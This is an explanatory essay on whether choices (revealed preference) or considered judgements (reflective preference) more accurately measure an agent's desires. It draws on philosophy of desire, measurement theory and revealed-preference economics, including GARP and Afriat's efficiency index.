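# Choices and considered judgements as measures of what an agent desires, and how to judge their accuracy

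## What the two measures are and what accuracy would mean

Revealed preference and reflective preference are two measures of what an agent (a person or anything else that acts on aims) desires. Revealed preference is what an observer infers from the agent's choices, and reflective preference is what the agent prefers after thinking the matter over. The two often disagree. For example, people save documentaries to a list and then watch something lighter. Many economists trust choices more than words, since people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. Other economists and many philosophers reply that haste and error affect choices, and that reflection can remove these effects. To judge which measure is more accurate, one needs to know what the measures ought to match.

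### Desires, weights and preferences

A desire is a state of wanting something, and it usually has several effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it. A desire can also persist with hardly any effect, as when someone wants new skates for two or three months but thinks of them only now and then.

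Philosophers call a desire intrinsic if the person wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if the person wants it as a means to something else. Many desires are both. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. The distinction matters for measurement because most things people choose are means. If a woman buys a train ticket, her purchase shows that she wanted the ticket, but not whether she wants to see her sister or to get out of the house. The answer depends partly on where she thinks the train goes and who she thinks will be there.

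Desire weight is how strongly an agent desires one thing relative to others. Philosophers disagree about what makes one desire stronger than another, but most accept that strength comes in degrees. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, someone desires the welfare of a child, Cecilia, and is more ready to act on that desire when wide awake than when very sleepy. It seems more plausible that sleepiness reduces the desire's effect on action than that it makes the person care less about Cecilia.

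A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are also subjective, meaning that a preference belongs to an agent and differs from the claim that one option is simply better. Preferences are related to desire weights, but one option can serve several desires. A tenant who prefers an expensive flat by the park to a cheap one by the station may desire quiet, greenery and money. Her preference shows which flat she favours overall, but not how much each desire contributed.

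### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines a man who insists to his friends that he loves classical music, but whose streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. An observer who infers from the listening record that he likes Taylor Swift is attributing a revealed preference to him, meaning one inferred from choices. His claim to love classical music is a stated preference, a term that covers any preference an agent reports, whether or not the agent has thought about it.

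A reflective preference is one that the agent holds or reports after considered judgement. The man would have one if he thought about what he gets from each kind of music, noticed that he likes to look cultivated, and then came to a view, which might favour either kind. A reflective preference still belongs to the actual person, who may remain ignorant or confused about some things, whereas an idealised preference is the one that person would have with full information and sound reasoning.

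Quick survey answers are stated preferences, not reflective ones. For example, to find out how people value a state of illness, health researchers may ask them to compare living in that state for certain with a gamble between full health and death. They can ask which chance of full health would make the gamble as good as the certain state, or which certain state would be as good as a given gamble. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, explains that the two questions often yield opposite preferences over the same pair of options, because the first makes people more inclined to favour certainty. The health economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a statistical correction in 2001, but they regarded it as a "quick and dirty" substitute for the better method of interviewing respondents and having them reconsider their inconsistent answers. Whatever a respondent settled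 on in such an interview would be a reflective preference.

We can treat an answer to a question as behaviour, like a purchase, or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, so choice and speech are not sharply distinct. Defenders of reflective preference generally have to treat answers as reports.

### Where the contrast comes from

Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. They used "utility" to mean a quantity of felt pleasure, and preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure these quantities, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to how people rank things. Preference then became the basic notion. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference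 through choice, without reference to mental states. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes how revealed preference theory reversed the older models, which derive choice from preference. The theory starts from choice and treats preference as a formal summary of it.

In *Not a behaviorist*, the historian Moscati (2019) argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which records only rank, from about the middle of 1938, and that the familiar picture of the young Samuelson as trying to rid economics of utility is therefore misleading. Hands, another historian of economics, dates revealed preference as a distinct stage to the 1950s. Most economists continued to think of preferences as mental, but it became common to treat choice as the best evidence of them.

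Critics raised two objections to that habit. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices look inconsistent unless we know that she wants fruit but also wants to be polite, and we can't learn that from the two choices alone.

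The other attack came from experiments. Until the 1980s, as Sugden recounts, economists assumed that each person's preferences were complete and consistent, did not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and showed in their choices. Behavioural researchers then found systematic patterns in choice that violated these assumptions. One influential response was that people still have orderly "true" preferences, but their choices do not reliably reveal them because of error. On that view, what people choose can differ from what they want, and researchers can study the difference.

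### What accuracy means

The JCGM, the committee of international bodies that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *measurement accuracy* as how closely a measured value agrees with the true value of the thing one means to measure. For desire, that thing is the agent's set of desire weights, so a measure is accurate to the extent that it matches them. The committee adds that accuracy has no numerical value, so one can only compare measurements, calling the one with the smaller error more accurate.

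A measure can go wrong in different ways, as a bathroom scale shows. If its reading varies by about half a kilo each time the same person steps on, it has noise, or random error. If it always reads two kilos too heavy, it has a bias, or systematic error. Averaging repeated readings reduces noise but not bias, which is why the JCGM has a separate term, *measurement trueness*, for how close the average of infinitely many readings would come to the right value. Even a scale with neither fault is no use for finding out how fit someone is, because it measures weight, not fitness.

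Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give a simple criterion for that last failure in *The concept of validity*. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Stafford retells an anecdote about a man who passes a showroom and says he would really like one of the sports cars. His companion, an economist, replies that he wouldn't, or he would have bought one. But among people who could never afford the car, a stronger desire for it doesn't lead to more purchases, so by this criterion their purchases don't measure that desire. Among richer people, both desire and price affect purchases, so their purchases are better described as a biased measure than an invalid one.

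A measure can also get the order of desires right but their sizes wrong. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, sets out the standard distinctions. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. It ranks minerals from softest to hardest, but the differences and ratios between its numbers mean nothing. On an interval scale such as Celsius, differences are meaningful, but ratios are not, because the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale such as mass in kilograms, ratios are meaningful too, so one object can be twice as heavy as another. An ordinal measure is enough to tell which of two things a person desires more, and for that purpose giving the desires weights of 3 and 2 is the same as giving them weights of 300 and 2. Sizes matter when someone has to weigh one strong desire against several weak ones.

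Measuring what an agent desires is also different from measuring what is good for the agent. If a smoker badly wants a cigarette, an accurate measure will show a strong desire, and an analyst who lowered it because smoking is harmful would make the measure less accurate. People also desire things that have little to do with their own welfare, such as justice for strangers or the survival of a tradition. Economists long treated preferences as a measure of welfare, so their writing often doesn't distinguish what people desire from what is good for them.

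### Dana's evenings

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. Each evening Dana chooses between a documentary and a comedy. She has two relevant desires, to learn something (weight 3) and to be amused (weight 2), and each film serves only one of them. Tiredness reduces the documentary's pull on her by 1.5 without weakening her desire to learn. She picks whichever film has the stronger pull.

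When Dana is rested, the documentary's pull is 3 and the comedy's is 2, so she would choose the documentary. In the evening she is tired, the documentary's pull falls to 1.5, and she chooses the comedy. An observer who sees only her evening choices will therefore wrongly conclude that she wants amusement more than learning. This error is a bias, so a longer record of evenings does not correct it and only makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. Tiredness is what the JCGM calls an *influence quantity*, something that changes the reading but not the thing measured. The committee's example is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod.

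Noise would affect the choices differently from tiredness. Suppose that passing moods also shift the documentary's pull each evening by an amount between −1.5 and +1.5, with every amount equally likely. Without tiredness, the agent would choose the documentary unless the shift fell below −1. That would happen on five evenings in six, so a count over a few weeks would give the right order. With tiredness, the agent would choose the documentary only if the shift were above +0.5, which would happen on one evening in three.

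If a colleague asks Dana over lunch what she wants, she might say "documentaries" because she wants to impress. Her answer happens to be correct, but she would have given it even if her weights had been reversed. If she thinks it over on a Sunday morning, she might conclude that learning matters to her three times as much as amusement. She is right that learning matters more, but she overestimates the ratio, which is actually 3 to 2. If each comedy satisfies her as much as the last, two comedies (4) outweigh one documentary (3), but her own estimate would still favour the documentary.

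Real film-watchers behave somewhat like this. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. The same customer kept films people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films they simply want to watch, such as action films. Customers who rented a "should" film before a "want" film were also more likely to return the two in the reverse order. Renting and returning are both choices, so the study compares choices made in advance with choices made once the films were at home. It does not establish which came closer to what the customers desired.

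### Judging accuracy without seeing the weights

Dana's case has an answer only because we stipulated the weights. Suppose instead that her desire to learn has weight 2, her desire to be amused has weight 3, tiredness has no effect, and pride adds 1.5 to the documentary whenever she reflects on what she wants. She still watches comedies every evening, by 3 to 2, and still concludes on Sunday that she wants the documentary, by 3.5 to 3. Nothing an observer can see has changed, but her choices are now accurate and her reflection is biased. In real cases nobody observes the weights, so disagreement between the two measures cannot by itself show which one is wrong.

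*Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* compares choosing and bidding to a pan balance and a spring scale, which should rank the same objects in the same order. But people in the study tended to choose a smaller, sooner gain over a larger, later one, and to bid more for the later one. If people have a fixed order of preference, at least one of the two procedures must be inaccurate.

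Some writers doubt that there is a true desire weight for either measure to match. *Preferences as fairness judgments* points out that forming a complete ranking that holds steady across contexts is mentally demanding for survey respondents, and perhaps few of them have done it before someone asks. Sugden imagines a prizewinner who may take either €100 or a gamble with an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks attractive when the options are seen as two possible gains, but less so when it is seen as a risk to €100 already in hand. He holds that it would be a mistake to ask which of the resulting preferences is the true one. If desire weights are like that in general, neither choice nor reflection can measure them accurately, because there is no true weight to measure. The doubt is easier to accept for an unfamiliar gamble than for a parent's desire that a child be well, and it may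 be right about some desires and wrong about others.

Desire is not the only unobservable thing that people measure. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The evaluation of uncertainties*, describe how the impossibility of checking a result against an "unknown and unknowable" true value has been a problem in physical measurement too. Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, questions whether even the temperature of a glass of water has a single true value. Physicists nevertheless have good thermometers, and Tal describes how they got them. Testing a thermometer seems to require a theory of temperature, which itself seems to require a thermometer to test. Investigators began with crude judgements of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with those judgements, used the instruments to correct them, and then compared instruments with one another. By the mid-nineteenth century they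 had settled on the expansion of air as a standard, after testing how well thermometers filled with different fluids reproduced their results.

It is uncertain whether anything similar can work for desires. Tal doubts that it will for well-being questionnaires, partly because ethical considerations bear on what they should measure. That reason has less force against desire weights, which concern what a person wants, not what would be good for them. But asking people a question sometimes changes their minds, a problem that doesn't arise with fluids in a tube.

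## Choosing the target: what makes one desire stronger than another

Dana's desires had weights only because we assigned them. For a real person, we first have to say what a desire's weight consists of. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, describes a woman who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. She has already had plenty of coffee and would get only a tiny amount of satisfaction from another cup, yet she goes out in the rain to get one. Someone who watches her will conclude that she wants the coffee more. If she thinks about which outcome would please her more, she may conclude that she wants the clean office more. Both conclusions rest on facts about her, and Baker admits having no clear intuition about which is right.

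If a desire's strength is its power to move her, her choice was the accurate measure, but if it is the happiness she would get, her reflection was. Defining the stronger desire as the one the agent acts on makes choice infallible, and defining it as the one the agent judges to be stronger makes reflection infallible, but we learn nothing about people from either definition. A useful definition needs other support, such as how well it explains what people do and feel.

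### Motivational force

On the most widely held theory, a desire is a readiness to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strength accordingly. One desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when she believes she can satisfy either desire but not both, each by a different action. This fits how people explain one another's actions. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman gives the example of Martha, who drives three hours for a short visit with Maia because she wants to see her very badly.

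Even on this theory, one desire can be stronger than another without any choice that shows it. In a case that Burdman takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, lightning leaves a man permanently unable to attempt anything. There would still be a fact about which of his desires had the greater motivational force at the time. Force is a causal power, and a choice shows it only if the agent has the relevant beliefs and nothing else interferes.

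Whether Dana's choices are accurate depends on how we read "all else is equal". If a desire's strength is how strongly it moves her at the moment of choice, she really does want the comedy more every evening, and her choices are accurate. If it is how strongly the desire moves her across the ordinary range of conditions, an observer needs to see her choose when rested as well as when tired. Strength at the moment of choice is a poor target because it changes so easily. Baker points out that an advertisement can make someone keener to buy a CD today, and that the same person may try to return it later. The theory therefore favours choices as the measure, as long as they are made in varied conditions.

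Some desires have little to do with action. A mathematician may want a certain proposition to be true, and someone may badly want a war to stop while believing that nothing they do could affect it. We can't tell from their choices how strong these desires are. Dennis Stampe describes the opposite problem. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and her nerves then lead her to serve that way. She is ready to do what she believes will cause a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Defenders of the view that ties desire to action can reply that a desire has the function of producing action, whereas the player's belief does not. That reply deals with the tennis player, but it doesn't help us measure how much someone wants the war to stop.

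### Felt intensity

Hunger and craving suggest another definition, in which a desire is stronger the more intensely the person feels it. Feelings come in degrees, and they sometimes show people what they wanted all along. Burdman imagines someone who insists that a promotion doesn't matter much to them, but whose great joy on getting it shows that it did.

But the felt intensity of a desire also changes when the desire does not. Burdman cites a 1998 experiment by Juliano and Brandon, in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected a chance to smoke soon. Burdman's desire to see a daughter again is also stronger than almost any other, yet Burdman hardly feels it while writing a paper, because nothing prevents them from meeting. If something did, the feeling would become desperate, though the desire would be no stronger. Defining strength by the pleasure that satisfaction would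 bring doesn't help much, since a depressed friend can still want your work to go well even if news of your success brings no joy.

Feelings are also hard to compare. Baker notes that the pride of finishing a first marathon is clearly more intense than the mild pleasure of a mediocre sitcom. But it is hard to know what it would mean to be exactly as proud of the marathon as one is pleased by the chance to watch television. If felt intensity is the target, there may be a correct order only where the gap is large, and we could not fault a measure for failing to rank desires that are closer in intensity.

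On this definition, what people report about their feelings is better evidence than what they choose. Tired people keep checking their email even though it doesn't satisfy them, and brain research has found that wanting and liking can each occur without the other. But reflection is better evidence here only when it consists of noticing feelings. Arguing with oneself at length about the merits of documentaries may make the report less accurate.

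### Judgements of value

Reflection is a better measure of desire if wanting something means judging it good. People often seem to do something simply because they think it is worth doing, as when a parent goes to a school meeting. If the strength of a desire is how good the person judges its object to be, careful thought about the object's merits is the natural way to measure it, and a choice that goes against that judgement misrepresents the desire.

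But people want things out of proportion to the value they see in them. Baker, citing Harry Frankfurt, notes that parents care more about their own children than about other people's without believing that their own are more valuable. Rats want to get away from cats, though they probably have no idea of goodness. Burdman cites Michael Stocker's case of a depressed man who thinks he is unworthy of anything good and strongly wants bad things to happen to him. We couldn't learn what this man wants by asking him what would be good.

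David Lewis added a formal objection. He showed that assuming a rational agent wants something to be true exactly as much as she believes it would be good leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational agents in this theory revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Several philosophers have answered by formulating the idea differently, so the ordinary cases are probably the more serious problem.

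Stampe and Graham Oddie propose that to want something is for it to seem good to you, which is different from believing that it is good. A thing can still seem good to someone who has concluded that it isn't. This version handles conflicts between desire and judgement better, but it also removes much of reflection's advantage as a measure of desire. If Dana decides on Sunday that documentaries are better films, her decision may not match how good the two films seem to her.

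### The size of a learning signal

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, treat an intrinsic desire as a brain state that commonly causes impulses to act, feelings and shifts of attention, but could exist without causing any of them. They hold that its role in learning makes it a desire. The brain's reward system produces a signal that depends on how the present outcome compares with the expected one, and the signal strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to that outcome. To want something for its own sake is for the representation of that thing to count as a reward in calculating this signal, and the strength of the desire is how much the representation contributes to the calculation.

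Suppose a woman hears that her sister has recovered from an illness and that her football team has won. If she wants her sister's health more than the win, the news of the recovery contributes more to the signal. But if she fully expected the recovery, the resulting signal will be small, so the theory defines a desire's strength by the contribution and not by the final signal.

This theory is attractive because it allows the strength of a desire to stay the same while its effects vary, as when sleepiness makes someone less ready to act for Cecilia's welfare. It also makes the strength of a desire a target that choice and reflection can measure but don't define. Both are effects of the desire, and other causes can distort them.

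According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly and Schroeder deny that an addict's desire is as strong as the addict's behaviour suggests. They argue that habit drives the behaviour, and that the drug creates great expectations of reward which then go unsatisfied. Someone who inferred desires from the addict's choices would therefore overestimate how much the addict desires the drug. Reflection has no direct access to a learning signal either. Burdman points out that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire.

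On the learning-based view, a creature could also want sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds or ever doing anything to bring the sun out, as long as sunny days shaped its learning. Many people would hesitate to call that wanting. Burdman accepts that a desire can be strong by having a large effect on learning, but denies that this is the only way.

### The best interpretation of the whole agent

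Some philosophers do not single out one effect of desire. For Lewis, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles people associate with desires. For Donald Davidson, people have the desires that an interpreter would attribute to them to make sense of their behaviour as a whole. Williams develops this second approach in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, arguing that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how that person would act, given their evidence.

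Williams starts with a simple version that uses only choices. An interpretation assigns the agent degrees of belief and desire weights. To find the expected weight of an option, we multiply the weight of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The interpretation fits a choice if no alternative has a higher expected weight than the chosen option.

Many different sets of weights can pass this test. When Dana is rested, a documentary is worth 3 to her, a comedy 2, and no film 0. She would be indifferent between a comedy for sure and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of a documentary and a 1/3 chance of no film, since 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. Subtracting 10 from each weight gives −7, −8 and −10. The gamble is then worth 2/3 × (−7) + 1/3 × (−10) = −8, the same as the comedy. With these weights, Dana would make all the same choices, but she would dislike every option and pick the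 least bad. More generally, if a set of weights *w* fits her choices, so does *aw* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. So even a complete record of what she would choose fixes her weights only on an interval scale, like Celsius.

Williams thinks that one person can desire something more than another person does. For example, Bob hates running and most other things, while his near-double loves running and most other things. The two would make the same choices but have different feelings, so Williams adds pleasure and displeasure to the evidence that an interpretation has to make sense of.

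Williams also considers letting interpreters favour reasonable desires over unreasonable ones. If someone slightly prefers granary bread to white, an interpreter should not conclude that they care about this as much as about being in a warm room rather than being tortured. Favouring reasonable desires rules out some absurd interpretations, but some people want odd things, and an interpreter who looks for the most reasonable psychology may explain an odd desire away.

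On this view, neither choice nor reflection automatically takes priority. What Dana says on Sunday is good evidence if it helps make sense of her other behaviour and feelings, and poor evidence if a wish to look cultivated explains it better. If two interpretations explain what she says and does equally well, Williams allows that there may be no fact about which one gives the true strength of the desire.

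### Whether there is a single answer

Burdman concludes from the counterexamples that strength has several dimensions. Besides motivation, feeling and valuation, these include two that concern time. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives discouragement, as when an athlete still wants to win after years of strict diets and hard training. Recurrence is how often a desire returns. For example, Renata, a teenage guitarist, thinks several times a day about the electric guitar she wants to buy. Addictive desires are strong in both ways, although single cravings are not always intense and people can typically resist each one. Burdman holds that no dimension is privileged, though one may matter more for a particular purpose.

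Suppose the desire for a clean office scores 5 for feeling and 0 for motivation, and the desire for coffee scores 1 for feeling and 3 for motivation. If the two dimensions count equally, the woman wants the office more, by 5 to 4. If motivation counts double, she wants the coffee more, by 7 to 5. Baker doubts that the two dimensions have a common scale on which to add them.

If one desire is stronger than another on every dimension, there is a single correct order even if pluralism is true. Otherwise, there may be a correct order for each dimension but none overall. Two researchers who disagree about whether choice or reflection is more accurate may then have different dimensions in mind. How often this happens depends on how closely the dimensions are correlated, which Burdman leaves to empirical research.

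Baker thinks so much indeterminacy would be strange, since it would be worst for questions such as whether to have children, which are the ones that make people ask what they want. Baker proposes that a judgement about what one wants most can partly make itself true, and compares it to a judge's ruling as understood by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A law bans vehicles from a park without making clear whether skateboards count, and a judge rules that they do. The police then stop skateboarders and lawyers cite the ruling, so the law now covers skateboards, even if the judge only meant to report what it already covered. Similarly, someone who is torn about having children may conclude that she wants them. By then planning for them and making an effort when her resolve weakens, she acquires the dispositions that help make a desire strong.

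A person's judgement can still be wrong if the existing facts already settle which desire is stronger. It can also fail to change how the person is inclined to act. Even when it does change this, some indeterminacy remains, because the person's feelings may stay the same. If Dana concludes that she wants documentaries and then watches comedies for a year, whether rested or tired, her conclusion probably hasn't changed what she is inclined to do.

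If Baker is right, it matters which moment a measurement is about. The conclusion someone reaches by thinking may be accurate about what she wants afterwards but not about what she wanted when she began. So comparing it with her choices last month could not show that it was wrong about what she wants now.

### Attraction, duty and Jill's glass of water

Some of the disagreement may arise because "desire" has two senses. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) discusses a case from Justin Gosling. A man badly wants to go for a walk after a morning's work, but a depressed acquaintance asks him to come round, and he goes with a sinking heart. In one sense he must have wanted to visit more than to walk, since he was free to do either. In another sense he didn't want to visit at all. Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural desire, a disposition to try to get something,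 and the second genuine attraction, which involves finding the thing appealing.

Strength means something different for behavioural desires and for attractions. A person's strongest behavioural desire is for whatever they would choose, the next strongest is for what they would choose if that were unavailable, and so on. These desires may therefore have an order but no magnitudes. The strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to the person. The two kinds of strength can differ greatly. In an example Heathwood borrows from Fred Feldman, a museum visitor named Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid that than to get almost anything else she wants that day, but she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and the thought that she won't be eaten by one brings her no joy or relief.

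Behavioural desire and attraction are both facts about what a person wants. Heathwood argues that only attraction is relevant to well-being, but that is a separate question from what the person desires. Voluntary choices reveal behavioural desire by definition, so we need no evidence to show that they are the better measure of it. They are a much poorer guide to attraction. One of Heathwood's examples is a smoker who craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month but refuses every one.

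The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman draws a similar distinction between preferences. Jill likes the idea of wine with dinner, but she drinks water because she has promised her husband that she will stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine. Hausman calls this an overall preference, which takes account of most of what matters to a person and competes with things like duties. We can also say that she preferred water, which he calls a total preference because it takes account of everything, including the promise.

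Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, objects that this does not make clear what an overall preference leaves out, and uses Heathwood's distinction to explain it. Jill's preference for wine reflects what genuinely attracts her, and her preference for water reflects everything that moves her. The distinction fits the case imperfectly, because Jill may love her husband and warmly want to keep her word to him. The promise is then part of what attracts her, though it still competes with the wine as a duty. Heathwood allows for such cases, since someone who lets a friend have the last slice of pizza may find it appealing that the friend gets it.

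Fanciullo concludes that choices necessarily reveal what people prefer in the behavioural sense, but are too weakly connected with genuine preference even to count as evidence of it. The second claim seems too strong. If Jill has made no promises and picks red wine over white, her choice is decent evidence that red appeals to her more. Fanciullo argues more convincingly that asking people doesn't solve the problem, because they are often mistaken about their own feelings.

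If Jill drinks water and later says, after careful thought, that she wanted wine, her choice and her report can both be accurate. Before calling either a mistake, a researcher has to check that both concern wanting in the same sense. The same applies to economists who look for latent preferences behind people's errors. The total sense seems the better target for measuring what an agent desires, because it includes all of Jill's desires, such as her desire to keep her promise. But we can know that she preferred water in total without knowing how much weight the promise had.

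### Whether desires or preferences are more basic

Looking for desire weights makes most sense if agents have them and their preferences follow from them. *Desires and Preferences* (2007) gives a simple picture on which an agent prefers X to Y if and only if X has more weight for that agent than Y. But the preferences could come first, and the weights could be a convenient summary of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a large enough set of minimally rational pairwise preferences determines how strong each preference must be. An economist can therefore calculate weights for an agent who has only preferences, so being able to calculate weights does not show that they were in the agent's mind.

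Fanciullo thinks that desires are more basic than preferences. Someone can want a glass of water now and want to catch a flight later without preferring either, because she has had no reason to compare them. If she then learns that getting the water would make her miss the flight, she forms a preference, and it seems to come from the desires she already had. Someone with no desire or aversion relating to either of two things does not seem able to prefer one to the other.

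According to Fanciullo, the philosopher John Pollock argued that a mind that built everything from pairwise preferences would have to store more of them than there are particles in the universe, whereas 600 basic facts about desires could do the same job. Suppose possible situations differ in ten features, each either present or absent. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations and 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776 pairs to compare. If each feature simply adds its own weight, ten numbers are enough to settle every comparison. With 300 features there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ situations, which is more than the common estimate of around 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

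The saving depends on the weights being additive. If Jill values wine more with dinner than on its own, her mind also has to store something about the combination. But only an enormous number of such combinations would eliminate so large a saving.

The argument also assumes that an agent has preferences about everything. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, defends a more modest view, on which preferences rank the actions open to an animal in its present situation and need not be conscious. Dehydration raises the ranking of actions that lead to water, and detecting a predator raises the ranking of defensive actions. Such rankings are useful because an animal cannot do everything at once, and its possible actions have very different drawbacks and benefits. Spurrett says that no organism has a comprehensive and consistent set of preferences.

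In a later paper, *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that even incomplete and noisy preferences can be worth having, and that they could have evolved before anything like beliefs. The evidence includes computer programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program can start with a random policy for what to do in each situation, adjust it whenever the reward differs from the expected reward, and come to rank its actions well without any model of the world.

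An animal that ranks its options as they come up avoids Pollock's storage problem, since five possible actions give it only ten pairs to compare. On Spurrett's account, the animal assigns an expected value to each action and ranks the actions by those values. Such a value is more like a desire weight than a bare comparison, except that it belongs to an action in a situation and not to a goal. So Spurrett's account avoids Pollock's objection, but it does not show that comparisons are more basic than values.

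Circular preferences would be better evidence for that. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no weights can fit, because X would have to weigh more than itself. *Desires and Preferences* points out that if preferences merely report weights, such a circle is impossible, not just irrational. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that computational efficiency cannot settle whether desires or preferences are more basic, and that a preference-based view makes it easier to explain some observed patterns in decisions. But someone's circular choices do not prove that their preferences are circular, because passing moods may change how strongly each option attracts them from one choice to the next, as they did for Dana.

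Spurrett is thinking more of rats and insects than of people, who can also keep a goal for years. But if human desires are partly like these rankings, some weights may exist only relative to a situation. Dana might then value the same two films differently in the evening and on Sunday morning, and her choices and her reflection could each be accurate about her desires at the time.

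## Inferring desires from choices

An observer who wants to infer Dana's desires from her choices works in three steps, whether the weights of those desires stay the same across situations or shift. The observer records what she chose and what else she could have chosen, checks whether the choices are consistent, and looks for weights that would lead to those choices. Each step depends on assumptions that come from outside the choices.

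### Testing choices for consistency

If a woman buys rice, we learn little about her preferences until we know what else was in the shop and how much money she had. Economists like to study purchases because prices and income determine which bundles of goods a person can afford.

If someone buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost the same or less, economists say that the purchase directly reveals a preference for A over B. If B would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have taken B and had money left over. If one purchase reveals a preference for A over B, and another reveals a preference for B over C, together they reveal a preference for A over C.

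The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B, no purchase may directly reveal a strict preference for B over A (Crawford and Tian, 2026, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*).

An agent who buys two goods on two occasions can violate it as follows. On the first occasion, the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, and the agent buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, or (2, 4). On the second, they cost 2 and 1, and the agent buys (4, 2).

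| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, the agent spends 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (2, 4), and the second reveals the opposite. If the agent had bought (1, 8) on the second occasion, also for 10, there would have been no conflict, because (1, 8) costs 17 at the first prices and the agent could not have afforded it then.

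The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them all. A utility function here just gives higher numbers to preferred bundles. It is well behaved if it is continuous, rises as the agent gets more, and is concave, which roughly means that further units add less and less. It fits the purchases if no bundle the agent could have afforded has a higher number than the one the agent bought.

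Afriat's theorem also turns the search for such a function into a problem in arithmetic. We look for a number *U* for each bundle and a positive number *λ* for each purchase, which represents the value of a little extra money at that point. For any two purchases *i* and *j*, the numbers have to satisfy

*U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ × (cost of bundle *i* at prices *j* − cost of bundle *j* at prices *j*).

In the example, when each bundle was bought, the other would have cost 2 less. So *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2*λ*₂ and *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2*λ*₁. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible if both *λ*s are positive, so no well-behaved utility function fits the two purchases.

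Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over many choices, so researchers also measure how far they fall short. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (1972) does this by shrinking the agent's budgets. At an efficiency level of 0.9, a purchase for 10 reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost 9 or less. The index is the highest level at which the conflicts disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle costs 8 both times. At any level above 0.8, it is still strictly cheaper than the shrunken budget, so the conflict remains. At 0.8, it costs exactly as much as the shrunken budget and the conflict disappears, so the index is 0.8. We can take this to mean that the agent may have wasted up to a fifth of the money.

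### How consistent people are

In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley 50 budget choices each. In each round, a participant saw a line and clicked a point on it to divide tokens between two accounts. The slope of the line set how many tokens in one account the participant had to give up for a token in the other. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one round, at half a dollar a token.

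Most participants scored close to 1, and only nine scored below 0.80. The researchers simulated 25,000 people who clicked at random. They averaged 0.60, with only 12 above 0.90 and none above 0.95, so the real participants were clearly not clicking at random.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), a larger study in the Netherlands, used the same kind of task with 25 rounds and found lower scores. Silverman (2015), one of the team, reports a mean of 0.881 and a median of 0.930 among 1,182 participants. A tenth of them scored 0.676 or less, and a quarter scored 0.998 or more. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, so consistency in the task seems to be related to decisions outside it. This link doesn't show what people desire, though, because they can manage money well whatever they want it for.

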